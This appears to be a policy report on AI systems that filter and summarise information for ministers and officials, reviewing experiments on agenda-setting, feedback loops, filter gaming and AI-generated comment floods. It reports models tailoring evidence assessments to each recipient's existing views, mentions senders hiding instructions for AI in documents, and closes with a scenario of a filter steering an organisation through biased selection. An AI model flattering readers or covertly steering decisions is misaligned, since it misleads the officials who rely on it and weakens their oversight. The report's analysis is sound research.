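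AlgorithmWatch attributes this to switching the politician, but the emails differed in more than the name. Esken's office said it supported strong regulation, and Merz's office said it worried about the costs. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The example therefore shows the model fitting its assessment to views the reader had already expressed, and the name alone might have had no effect.

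AlgorithmWatch also cautions that similar changes sometimes made no difference, and that in some cases the chatbot's answer included a note that it had been prompted to support a particular view. The tests were small and not designed to measure how often such reversals happen.

Even an occasional reversal matters, because neither office would have reason to suspect one. Each would go to the hearing believing that a neutral reading of the evidence supported its side. Human analysts might also write different talking points for each politician, but most would be uncomfortable giving them opposite accounts of what the research shows.

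In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The model gave it 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, and 0.58 when the prompt named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model found it implausible that the foundation would make this argument. It had some reason for suspicion, since AlgorithmWatch had swapped the sources, but the argument was the same. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it goes against its author's usual position. The memo a minister most needs to see may be one in which a department admits that its own programme isn't working, and a briefing tool with this tendency could give that memo little weight.

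During Norway's 2025 election campaign, Geiß compared how much attention AI chatbots, search engines and news websites gave to different issues, candidates and parties. When users asked ordinary questions, the chatbots emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the news media. The main difference was that the chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news media focused on the large ones. When users mentioned personal details, such as their occupation or ideology, the chatbots' emphasis shifted significantly towards particular issues and parties. A small survey suggested that this had little effect on the campaign, because few voters used chatbots and most of those who did asked ordinary questions.

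Civil servants may be more likely than voters to ask questions in ways that shift an answer's emphasis. AlgorithmWatch found that official guidance and training often advise them to add context to a prompt, such as which minister will read the answer. Naming the minister can make a briefing more relevant, for example by focusing a trade briefing on agriculture, but it may also bring the briefing closer to what that minister already thinks. AlgorithmWatch supports advice to try several versions of a prompt, which would at least show whether the answer depends on the wording.

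The reassuring part of the Norwegian result also has a drawback for ministers. If a chatbot emphasises the same issues as the news media, it will not give undue prominence to odd subjects, but it is also unlikely to help a minister who already reads the newspapers notice what they leave out, such as a slowly developing problem that journalists have overlooked.

### The case for AI briefings

Laura Gilbert, a former director of the Incubator for AI, argues in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that human briefings can be very poor. She recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. She argues that policies almost always fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, and that often nobody asks the people who have to carry out a policy.

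One of Gilbert's examples is a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales, launched in 2014 without a pilot. Payments to private companies depended on how many people reoffended, but the data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The number of repeat offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million. Probation staff had objected to the reform from the start, so a better briefing would have helped only if ministers had been willing to listen to it.

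Gilbert's other example fits the argument better. In 2022, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert suspects that the people who made this decision had not read 60 years of research on how labels affect people who have committed crimes. An AI assistant could have found that research in minutes. But Gilbert says the evidence is mixed and that no study clearly shows that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. A summary that broadened the studies' conclusions, as many did in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, could have left ministers with a different mistaken belief.

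AI can also examine a briefing without shortening it. The UK's Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox, now called DBT Assist, which includes a checker for the papers that officials send to ministers. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who called it "an independent pair of eyes" that challenges a paper's argument and evidence. One user's praise is weak evidence that the checker works. But this approach is less risky than summarising because the original paper still reaches the minister, and the official who wrote it is well placed to judge whether a criticism is fair.

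In at least one setting, AI has written better summaries than people. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) describes experiments with more than 5,000 participants on the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a group with differing opinions can share. Its statements outperformed those of human mediators and still included criticisms from the minority. The participants could read a draft and object to it before the system wrote the final version. People whose problems appear in a minister's briefing usually don't see it, so they can't point out what is missing.

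## Does choosing what people see change what they decide?

If an AI briefing leaves out a problem, the omission matters only if the minister would otherwise have acted on it. Choosing what people see can affect what they pay attention to, believe and decide, and each effect can occur without the others. A mayor may read about a policy and doubt that it works, or believe that it works but have no money for it. A minister may also approve a proposal without changing any belief, because it was the only one on the desk that week.

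Few experiments measure all three effects. Most of them study voters or social media users, who are far easier to recruit than ministers.

### Search results and social media feeds

Early evidence on attention came from a television study published in 1982. Shanto Iyengar and colleagues edited extra stories about one problem, such as pollution or weak national defences, into a week of evening news and showed it to residents of New Haven. Viewers generally came to rate that problem as more important. The exception was inflation, which they had already rated as very important at the start.

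In a 2015 article, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of search results affects voters' preferences. Undecided voters used a mock search engine to read about election candidates. Everyone could open the same web pages, but for some people the pages favouring one candidate came first. These rankings raised the number of people who preferred that candidate by 20% or more. Some versions hid the bias so well that participants showed no awareness of it.

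The 20% is a proportional increase. If 50 out of 100 people would have chosen a candidate anyway, the ranking raises that to 60, so it changed 10 people's choices. Some participants were Americans reading about an Australian election, on which they had few opinions and no other source of information. Most voters in a real election have opinions and other sources. But an official who must form a view on an unfamiliar subject from a ranked list of documents is in much the same position as those participants.

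Early experiments on real social media feeds found much smaller effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one selected and ordered by an algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which were published in 2023. The change greatly altered the political content users saw, and they used the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Another of the 2023 studies, cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

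Gauthier and colleagues suspected that these studies should have tested turning the algorithm on rather than off, because turning it off may do little if it has already changed whom people follow. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment could also measure the effect of turning the algorithm on.

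Among the 1,206 users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm changed policy priorities. Typically Republican concerns, such as inflation, immigration and crime, made up 42.5% of the priorities of users who switched and 37.8% of the priorities of those who did not, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Users' scores come in thirds, which suggests that they count how many of a person's top three priorities are on the Republican list. If so, the difference amounts to one more Republican priority for about one user in seven.

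These users also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and of Ukraine's president, but their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. As in the Meta studies, turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these political attitudes.

The pattern fits what the algorithm did to the feed. It showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. Users who were new to the algorithm started following conservative activists, whose posts would keep arriving even if they later turned it off. Similarly, a department that switched off a biased filter might not get its old agenda back, because officials would keep the contacts and interests they had acquired while using it. This explanation is uncertain because only about a quarter of users had chosen the chronological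 feed beforehand, and they may differ from the rest in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure.

In another experiment on X, published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed only the order of posts in the algorithmic feed. A browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The study's main outcome was hostility, so it provides little evidence about policy priorities. Of the feed experiments, the one by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to measuring an effect on a person's agenda, and the effect was modest.

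### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

The best evidence on officials comes from two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, one measuring beliefs and the other decisions (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021, *How Research Affects Policy*).

In the beliefs experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then see the result of a study of such a programme and revise their estimate. When the result was worse than they had expected, officials on average gave it a weight of about 0.65 if the study was large and 0.24 if it was small, where 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means adopting it. The weights for better-than-expected results were about 0.76 and 0.34, but the difference between good and bad news could be due to chance. About a quarter of the officials did not change their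 estimates at all, but on average officials gave no less weight to results that contradicted their first estimate.

Officials used the sample size when they knew it, although Hjort and colleagues calculate that they should probably have given it more weight. Some AI summaries leave out the size of a study, which removes information that these officials relied on.

In the policy experiment, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers letters to remind them to pay, a cheap and well-tested policy. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities sent reminders of some kind. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by about 10 percentage points.

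The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. It also applies only to mayors who attended. Most invited mayors did not, so the invitation itself raised adoption by only about 4 points.

Hjort and colleagues could not fully separate the three effects. More than a year later, mayors who attended and their tax officials had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that the research persuaded them. But some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, or started thinking about unpaid taxes. If the session had only drawn attention to unpaid taxes, municipalities should also have offered taxpayers more financial incentives to pay, and they did not. A recommendation to send letters, without any research behind it, might have worked just as well.

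This uncertainty matters less for a study of gatekeepers than for a study of research. Whichever explanation is right, some municipalities adopted a policy because somebody put it in front of the mayor. But reminder letters cost little and offend few voters, and a 45-minute session would probably do less for an expensive or unpopular policy.

### Information that officials ignored

American legislators responded very differently to an offer of information about their own voters. Many of them misjudge what those voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 politicians and found that the state legislators among them, from both parties, greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Later research that Alex Furnas discusses in the Niskanen Center's *elites misperceive the public* gives less support to a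 general conservative bias and finds instead that people in politics tend to assume the public agrees with them.

*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports two experiments that tried to correct legislators' mistakes about what their voters think. The researchers invited 2,346 legislators to open an online dashboard showing opinion in their own districts. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate about their voters' opinions afterwards.

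The low opening rates are the stronger result. Even if all 2,346 legislators had been in the first experiment, only about 260 would have seen the dashboard, which may be too few to detect a modest improvement in accuracy. The contrast with Brazil may be due to how the information arrived. The mayors had already travelled to a convention and sat with a presenter for 45 minutes, whereas the legislators only received a link. Legislators may also feel that they already know their voters, while few mayors have firm views on reminder letters.

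Officials do sometimes change their views on political subjects when they get new information. In *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues found that legislators became less willing to support undemocratic practices after learning that they had misjudged the other party's supporters. In a study published in 2011, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent some New Mexico state legislators results from a poll of their own district before a vote on a spending proposal. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. The selected information directly affected a binding decision, although this evidence comes from one vote in one state.

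These studies suggest that putting a matter before an official does not reliably lead to action. The official may not open the message, may not believe it, or may be unable to act on it.

### Advice from an algorithm

Marking a message in red is a form of advice, so it matters how readily officials follow advice from a computer. Researchers have looked for two errors. Automation bias means following a computer's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes.

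Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in the Netherlands, in a 2023 article. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias in this sense. But people who give too much weight to advice from any source could still defer to an algorithm too often, and comparing two kinds of advice would not reveal this.

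In a second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in a third study, of more than 1,300 civil servants. That study took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the result may not last once memories of the scandal fade.

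Dutch police officers also preferred advice they already agreed with. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) tested them with a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. Officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not change their trust. This preference gives officers some protection against a faulty system, but it would also make it hard for a fair system to correct an officer's prejudices.

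A small experiment suggests that people often miss mistakes in the fluent text that language models produce. For *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 professionals to judge whether an AI system had answered 15 reasoning questions correctly. When the answer was right, they recognised this 71% to 81% of the time, depending on its length. When it was wrong, they noticed only 25% to 54% of the time, even though the reasoning above each wrong conclusion was sound and pointed to the right one. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, and the experiment did not test how well people would have done without AI.

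The police officers could compare a recommendation with their own sense of the case, but a caseworker has no intuition about a letter that the filter left at the bottom of the pile. Officials' habit of trusting their own judgement first therefore protects them from bad advice but gives little protection against bad selection.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were better than champion debaters at changing people's minds on political issues. An adviser with that skill could in principle steer a minister by arguing a little at a time, without stating a view.

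Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of covert influence on the public. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but one of them then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

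Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. On a finer scale of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a roughly tenfold difference.

This is good evidence that a chatbot people use for other things does not easily change their politics in secret. It fits the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that the large effects found in persuasion studies have not appeared outside them. However, the comparison does not show that secrecy weakens arguments, because much of the difference may come from who chose the subject. The open chatbot discussed only the policy and could make the user think about it, which is a form of positive agenda power. The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, which may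 happen only occasionally in ordinary use. The researchers may also have measured the effect of the open conversation sooner after it took place.

Telling people that a chatbot will try to persuade them gives them some defence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation with this warning and the chatbot's exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues studied, by at least 2 points on each. Readers who know about a slant can discount the arguments they see, but a minister who is warned that a briefing may be incomplete still doesn't know what is missing.

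### A matter that never arrives

The small effect in the covert experiment is a poor guide to what happens when a filter withholds a matter entirely. The covert chatbot had to change an opinion the user already held, and the user could hear about the policy elsewhere. Withholding a matter can affect a decision without changing anyone's mind. A caseworker who believes that homeless claimants need urgent help will still do nothing for a man sleeping in his car if the caseworker never sees his letter.

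The effect of withholding a matter can be written as a difference between two chances:

effect of withholding = chance of action if the decision maker sees it − chance of action if not

For the Brazilian mayors, these chances were about 42% and 32%, an effect of 10 points, because many municipalities would have sent reminder letters anyway. For the man's letter, they might be 95% and 5%, an effect of 90 points without any change in the caseworker's opinions. The effect is close to zero if the minister would reject the matter anyway, or if it is already on the front page of every newspaper.

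The average effect of withholding a matter from a decision maker can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 matters reach an office and 40 of them deserve action. Withholding any of the 40 lowers its chance of action by 90 percentage points, and withholding any of the others changes nothing. The average effect is then 3.6 points. A researcher who reported only that figure might conclude that selection has little effect, even though it would decide the outcome for nearly all of the 40.

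The same reasoning suggests that negative agenda power is more dependable than positive agenda power. Kalla and Porter could not get most legislators to open a dashboard, and more than a year after the Brazilian convention, most mayors who attended the session were still not sending reminders. A gatekeeper who wants to block a matter faces neither obstacle, as long as the decision maker has no other way to hear of it.

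### From voters to ministers

Some of the findings about the public probably apply to officials too. Ranking affects attention because people run out of time before they reach the end of a list, and ministers have less time than most. Iyengar's viewers and the users of X both came to care more about subjects that appeared more often, and it would be surprising if ministers did not. The effect could be much larger or smaller for ministers, though. They have expert staff and must defend their decisions in public, which should make them harder to steer, but they also decide on many subjects that are new to them, which may make them easier to steer.

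The findings that social media feeds do not change party loyalty are much less relevant. A filter in a benefits office is unlikely to change anyone's politics, but it can still do serious harm. Social media users also see thousands of posts, many on the same few subjects, so losing one makes little difference, whereas an office may receive only one letter about a particular fault.

The table sorts the main experiments by the effects they measured.

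| Experiment | People | What the researchers varied | Effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Users of X | Which posts appeared, and in what order | Attention and belief |
| Kalla and Porter | US legislators | Nothing withheld; all could open a dashboard | Attention and belief |
| Velez and colleagues | Members of the public | Covert or open argument | Belief |
| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors | An invitation to hear about one policy | Belief and decision |
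| *'Just like I thought'* | Dutch police officers | Advice from a mock system | Decision, in a simulation |

None of these experiments randomly varied which real matters an AI filter put before officials and then recorded what the officials did. Such an experiment need not deprive anyone of help they would otherwise get. In the office with 40 deserving matters a month and room for 20, half must wait anyway. Staff could deal with emergencies first and then draw lots among matters that the filter ranks about equally. Researchers would record every matter in the draw and check some months later which had led to a question, a change of view or a decision.

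A trial would need about 360 matters in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one among the Brazilian mayors (42% against 32%). If all 20 places went into the draw, one minister's office would need about a year and a half to collect that many, and ten offices together could do it in two months.

The draw would measure how much selection affects decisions, whoever does it. To find out what difference the AI system makes, the offices could also randomly assign either the filter or the minister's private secretaries to pick the 20 matters each week.

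## How do feedback and gaming distort a filter over time?

A trial like this would test a filter over a few months. Afterward, developers retrain the filter on records of how staff handled earlier items, and people who write to the office learn what gets a reply. Either process can make a filter that worked well at first worse at finding what matters.

### Why a filter needs a proxy

Developers train a filter on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for importance, because nobody can train it on importance itself. It may take ten years to find out whether a warning about a flood wall deserved a minister's attention, and people may still disagree about it then. Offices record many such proxies in their routine work, such as which papers the minister opened, which emails got a reply and which letters staff flagged.

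Social media companies have long relied on proxies of this kind. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

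The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet), which is a moderate difference. They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. But when users said whether they wanted to see the tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it did well on that proxy. But it was hardly better than a list of recent tweets at showing people what they said they wanted.

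One remedy is to rank content by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each user's roughly 20 tweets by that user's own ratings. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The remaining tweets were about as hostile to that side as before. This is weak evidence about what a platform could do with millions of tweets, because the simulation had only about 20 per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. Milli and colleagues also cite research on Facebook that found the reverse for race and religion: ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own group. The bias of a proxy is therefore hard to predict.

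### What a minister opens

A filter trained on what a minister opened will learn the minister's habits. Some of these reflect good judgement, but a minister may also open an email because it contains a personal attack, or leave a paper on pensions unopened for weeks because it is difficult.

Ranking can also turn a mild habit into a strict rule. Suppose 20 papers on railways and 20 on prisons arrive each month, and the minister has been opening 12 of the railway papers and 8 of the prison papers. If a filter uses only a paper's subject to predict how likely the minister is to open it, and ranks papers by that likelihood, it will put every railway paper above every prison paper. If there is room for 20, the minister will see nothing about prisons. Next month's records will contain no prison papers that the minister opened, so the retrained filter will have even less evidence that the minister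 would open one.

Ratings would help with the personal attacks, since few ministers would say they wanted more of them. They might not help with unwelcome news. A minister who gave low ratings to a critical inspectorate's memos would get fewer of them, just as ratings would have given the users in Milli and colleagues' study fewer tweets from their opponents.

### Two regions with the same problems

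Suppose a care home inspectorate covers two regions, North and South, with the same number of problems. By chance, its records contain 55 confirmed problems from North and 45 from South. A filter flags letters based on these records, and inspectors use the flags to choose where to go. They make 100 visits a month, each visit confirms one problem, and only visits add new records.

The table compares two ways of dividing the visits between the regions. The first divides them in proportion to each region's records. The second gives 80 to the region with more records and 20 to the other.

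| | Records if visits are proportional (North, South) | North's share | Records if the leader gets 80 visits (North, South) | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55, 45 | 55% | 55, 45 | 55% |
| Month 1 | 110, 90 | 55% | 135, 65 | 68% |
| Month 2 | 165, 135 | 55% | 215, 85 | 72% |
| Month 3 | 220, 180 | 55% | 295, 105 | 74% |

With proportional visits, North's share stays at 55% and never falls to the correct 50%. The evidence also seems to get stronger. A statistician would dismiss 55 against 45 as chance, but 220 against 180 just passes the usual significance test, even though the regions are identical. If the leading region gets 80 visits, North's share climbs towards 80%, and each month's data seem to justify the inspectorate's focus on North.

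*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this feedback in a formal model. Each day a police officer visits one of two areas, with chances proportional to the crimes on record there, and any crime the officer finds is added to the record. If the areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of the records settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck. By the paper's formula, if the system starts with 55 recorded crimes in the first area and 45 in the second, the first area's share will usually end between 45% and 65%. If it starts with 6 and 4, that share could end almost anywhere between 30% and 86%, so a new system with few records is especially vulnerable.

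If the crime rates differ at all, proportional visits are no longer stable. Ensign and colleagues proved that with rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second area. With rates this close and an equal start, however, the records would have to grow billions of times over before the second area had 90% of them. Larger differences, or a system that gradually discards old records, speed this up. Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, with old records fading by 1% a day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the system was sending every patrol to one area, when that area's correct share was about 57%.

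Their correction is to discard records in proportion to the attention that produced them. In the care home example, North gets 80% of the visits, so the inspectorate would discard 80% of its new records and keep 16 of the 80. South gets 20%, so the inspectorate would discard 20% and also keep 16. After three months, North's share would be down to about 53% and still falling. An office that wants to keep all its data can instead give less weight to records from heavily visited regions. The inspectorate would also have to drop the 80–20 rule, because the correction only fixes the records. The correction can't help a region that gets no visits, because there are no records to adjust.

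In Ensign and colleagues' policing model, crimes that residents report themselves weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Letters to a government department are like those reports because they arrive regardless of where officials have been looking. A filter for letters should therefore be less prone to runaway feedback than a police patrol, as long as its training data don't depend on what staff noticed earlier. But the data often do depend on that, as with the DWP's filter for benefit claimants' messages, which learned from flags that staff had put only on messages containing certain keywords. People whose letters go unanswered may also stop writing, in which case even the number of letters will understate the problem.

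### Writing for the filter

People who want attention will adapt to whatever gets it. Suppose a filter flags 60 letters a day, 40 of them urgent, and staff have time to read only 60. If the writers of 100 other letters a day, none of them urgent, learn which phrases trigger a flag, the filter will flag 160 letters and its precision will fall from 67% to 25%. Staff who pick 60 of those at random will find about 15 of the 40 urgent letters.

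These writers needn't be dishonest. A tenant who has waited six months for a repair may sincerely call it urgent, and a good welfare adviser tells clients to put the most serious facts first. People who have no adviser and don't know the right words lose out, such as a man who mentions on his second page that he is sleeping in his car.

Keeping the phrases secret helps only partly. An organisation that sends hundreds of letters can work out from the replies which wording succeeds, but a person who writes once can't. Developers could retrain the filter to ignore overused phrases, but some people in real danger use the same phrases. Some senders may also hide instructions for the AI system in a document.

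### A surge of AI-written letters

AI chatbots can help people who don't know the right words, but they also make it easy to send many letters. Thomas (2026) reported in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Newport City Council in Wales faced a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that was "only growing".

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for such surges in 2,288 services across 12 countries. They found 84 cases in which demand had changed and either officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. Officials did so in 58 of them. In 87% of cases, people used language models to produce sophisticated legal text cheaply and submitted it themselves. Letters became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which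 hear disputes over benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and officials under pressure may find AI a convenient explanation. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about English councils, reported that complaints rose 33% in a year, across every service, and attributed this to a widening gap between what people expect and what they receive. But Schmitz and colleagues could count only surges that somebody had publicly blamed on AI, so they probably missed many. They judged the strain so far to be moderate.

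A surge also includes letters from people who had a good case all along but couldn't face the forms. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants in the German social courts had become more likely to win. But if their chances stayed the same, a 55% rise in claims would mean 55% more people winning a benefit that the authorities had refused them.

### Comments on clean air rules in California

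Organised campaigns can use the same tools to make a few opinions look like many. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. The rules would have averted an estimated 2,500 early deaths, according to Government Technology. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a consultant had hired CiviClick, which sells AI-powered campaign software, to generate the comments, and that the consultant's firm also works for the parent company of the local gas utility.

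The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name. Even if those five were typical, the share of comments sent without the person's knowledge could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign. The company had run a large outreach operation, so many of the comments may have come from real people who clicked a button.

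In a second case, the San Francisco Bay Area's regulator was considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported that a software company that uses AI, paid by a business group called the Bay Area Council, had sent at least 85 of the letters against the rule. The regulator's staff noted what looked like local opposition and recommended a year's delay. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign, though the council did not say what the money was for.

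Neither case proves that AI wrote any of the comments. The clearest confirmed example is a 2019 experiment. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a language model to write about 1,000 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and Weiss later withdrew them. Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases also include comments on German environmental assessments, English local plans and Japan's energy plan. Schmitz and colleagues report that authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed some responses in batches. Dismissing responses this way saves time, but it may discard the views of people who used a chatbot only because they find writing hard.

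### Machines writing to machines

A letter to a government department used to take perhaps an hour to write and a few minutes to read. The effort limited how many letters arrived and was some indication of how much the matter meant to the writer. Now a chatbot can write four pages in a minute, so reading a letter takes more work than writing it.

Many offices will respond with filters of their own. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools explicitly to deal with the surge, for example to analyse comments on local plans or to detect fake medical certificates. Each office may be right to do this and still end up worse off than before the surge. Suppose an office can read 300 letters a day and used to receive 300, so it found all 30 urgent ones. If the number of letters doubles but still only 30 are urgent, staff who read 300 at random will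 find 15. A filter that picks 300 with a recall of 80% will find 24, which is a good reason to buy it, but the office will still miss six urgent letters a day that it would have found before the surge.

The filter then gives senders a reason to use more AI. If it favours clear, complete letters in official language, a chatbot is the easiest way to write them, and letters from people who write by hand become even less likely to get through. The office then has to raise its threshold or buy a better filter to handle the extra letters.

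A message can lose meaning when one AI system expands it and another summarises it. If a chatbot turns a claimant's two-line plea for help into four pages about his legal rights, the department's system may summarise the rights and leave out the plea.

Older defences against mass mail are also losing their value. Tools that look for near-identical text work well against copied letters, but a campaign can now have a language model reword every letter. The UK House of Commons has an AI tool of this kind, which lists earlier parliamentary questions at least 80% similar to a new one so that staff can decide whether it is a duplicate. When an MP asked how accurate the tool was, the official reply in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) described it as helpful but gave no error rate.

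Offices can instead make it harder to send requests, through measures such as fees, identity checks or limits on how many a person may send. Governments took steps like these in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect this to become the usual response because it is quick, but warn that it tends to deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers. Limits on the number of requests also don't prevent a 4,000-page submission. British public bodies can refuse information requests that cost too much to answer or are vexatious. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, official guidance has them judge whether a request is vexatious by its burden, motive and value, not by how somebody produced it. The same test seems right for letters.

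Replying with AI can hurt MPs politically. Davey (2026) argues in *The Slop Gap* that AI has brought Parliament a surge of correspondence, but that the public still expects MPs not to use AI in their replies, and critics have attacked MPs who do.

### Human staff also have habits

Humans have all of these weaknesses too. Private secretaries learn what their minister likes to read, and the US Supreme Court's new law clerks recommended fewer cases in summer. Lobbyists were influencing officials long before there were filters to game. In Los Angeles, human board members received the 20,000 comments, and the gas utility and its allies had also urged mayors to write and testify. The consultant behind the campaign said the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said so in a sponsored article and had an interest in making his work sound effective.

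People sometimes notice what a filter would miss. Staff in Los Angeles were suspicious of an email that thanked the regulator's director for opposing a rule his own agency had written. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named as senders had never written them. A system that only counted comments for and against would have included these emails. Software could catch other signs of fakery more reliably than people, such as many messages from one address under different names, if it were programmed to look for them.

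One secretary may ignore a phrase that impresses another, and a secretary's replacement brings different habits. But a phrase that gets past a shared AI filter works in every office that uses it, and a filter retrained on its own earlier choices can keep an old bias long after the staff who introduced it have gone.

A filter is easier to correct than an official's judgment, however. An inspectorate that finds it has been sending 80% of its visits to one region can reweight its records and retrain the filter within days, but an official who has spent ten years hearing mostly about that region can't discard most of what they heard. This correction requires a log of where the visits went, which the inspectorate must have kept from the start.

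## Could an AI steer an organisation by choosing what its leaders see?

Old habits and clever letter writers push a filter's mistakes in several directions at once. If the mistakes all ran the same way, a filter could gradually change what an organisation does, even though people still took every decision. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders rely on the filter to choose what they read.
2. They can't check most of the unshown items.
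3. The filter's choices consistently lean one way.
4. The leaders' other sources of information weaken, or pass through similar systems.
5. Therefore the organisation's decisions drift that way.

The minister's office has 40 deserving matters a month and room for 20. Suppose half of the 40 would cost one large supplier money. The table compares a filter that ignores the effect on the supplier with one that is biased towards the supplier.

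| Each month | Even-handed filter | Leaning filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving matters shown that would cost the supplier money | 10 | 6 |
| Other deserving matters shown | 10 | 14 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |

Over a year, the minister would consider 72 instead of 120 matters that threaten the supplier's income. Every paper the minister saw would be worth considering, the minister might decide each one well, and the filter's scores would look normal.

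### Emperors and their secretaries

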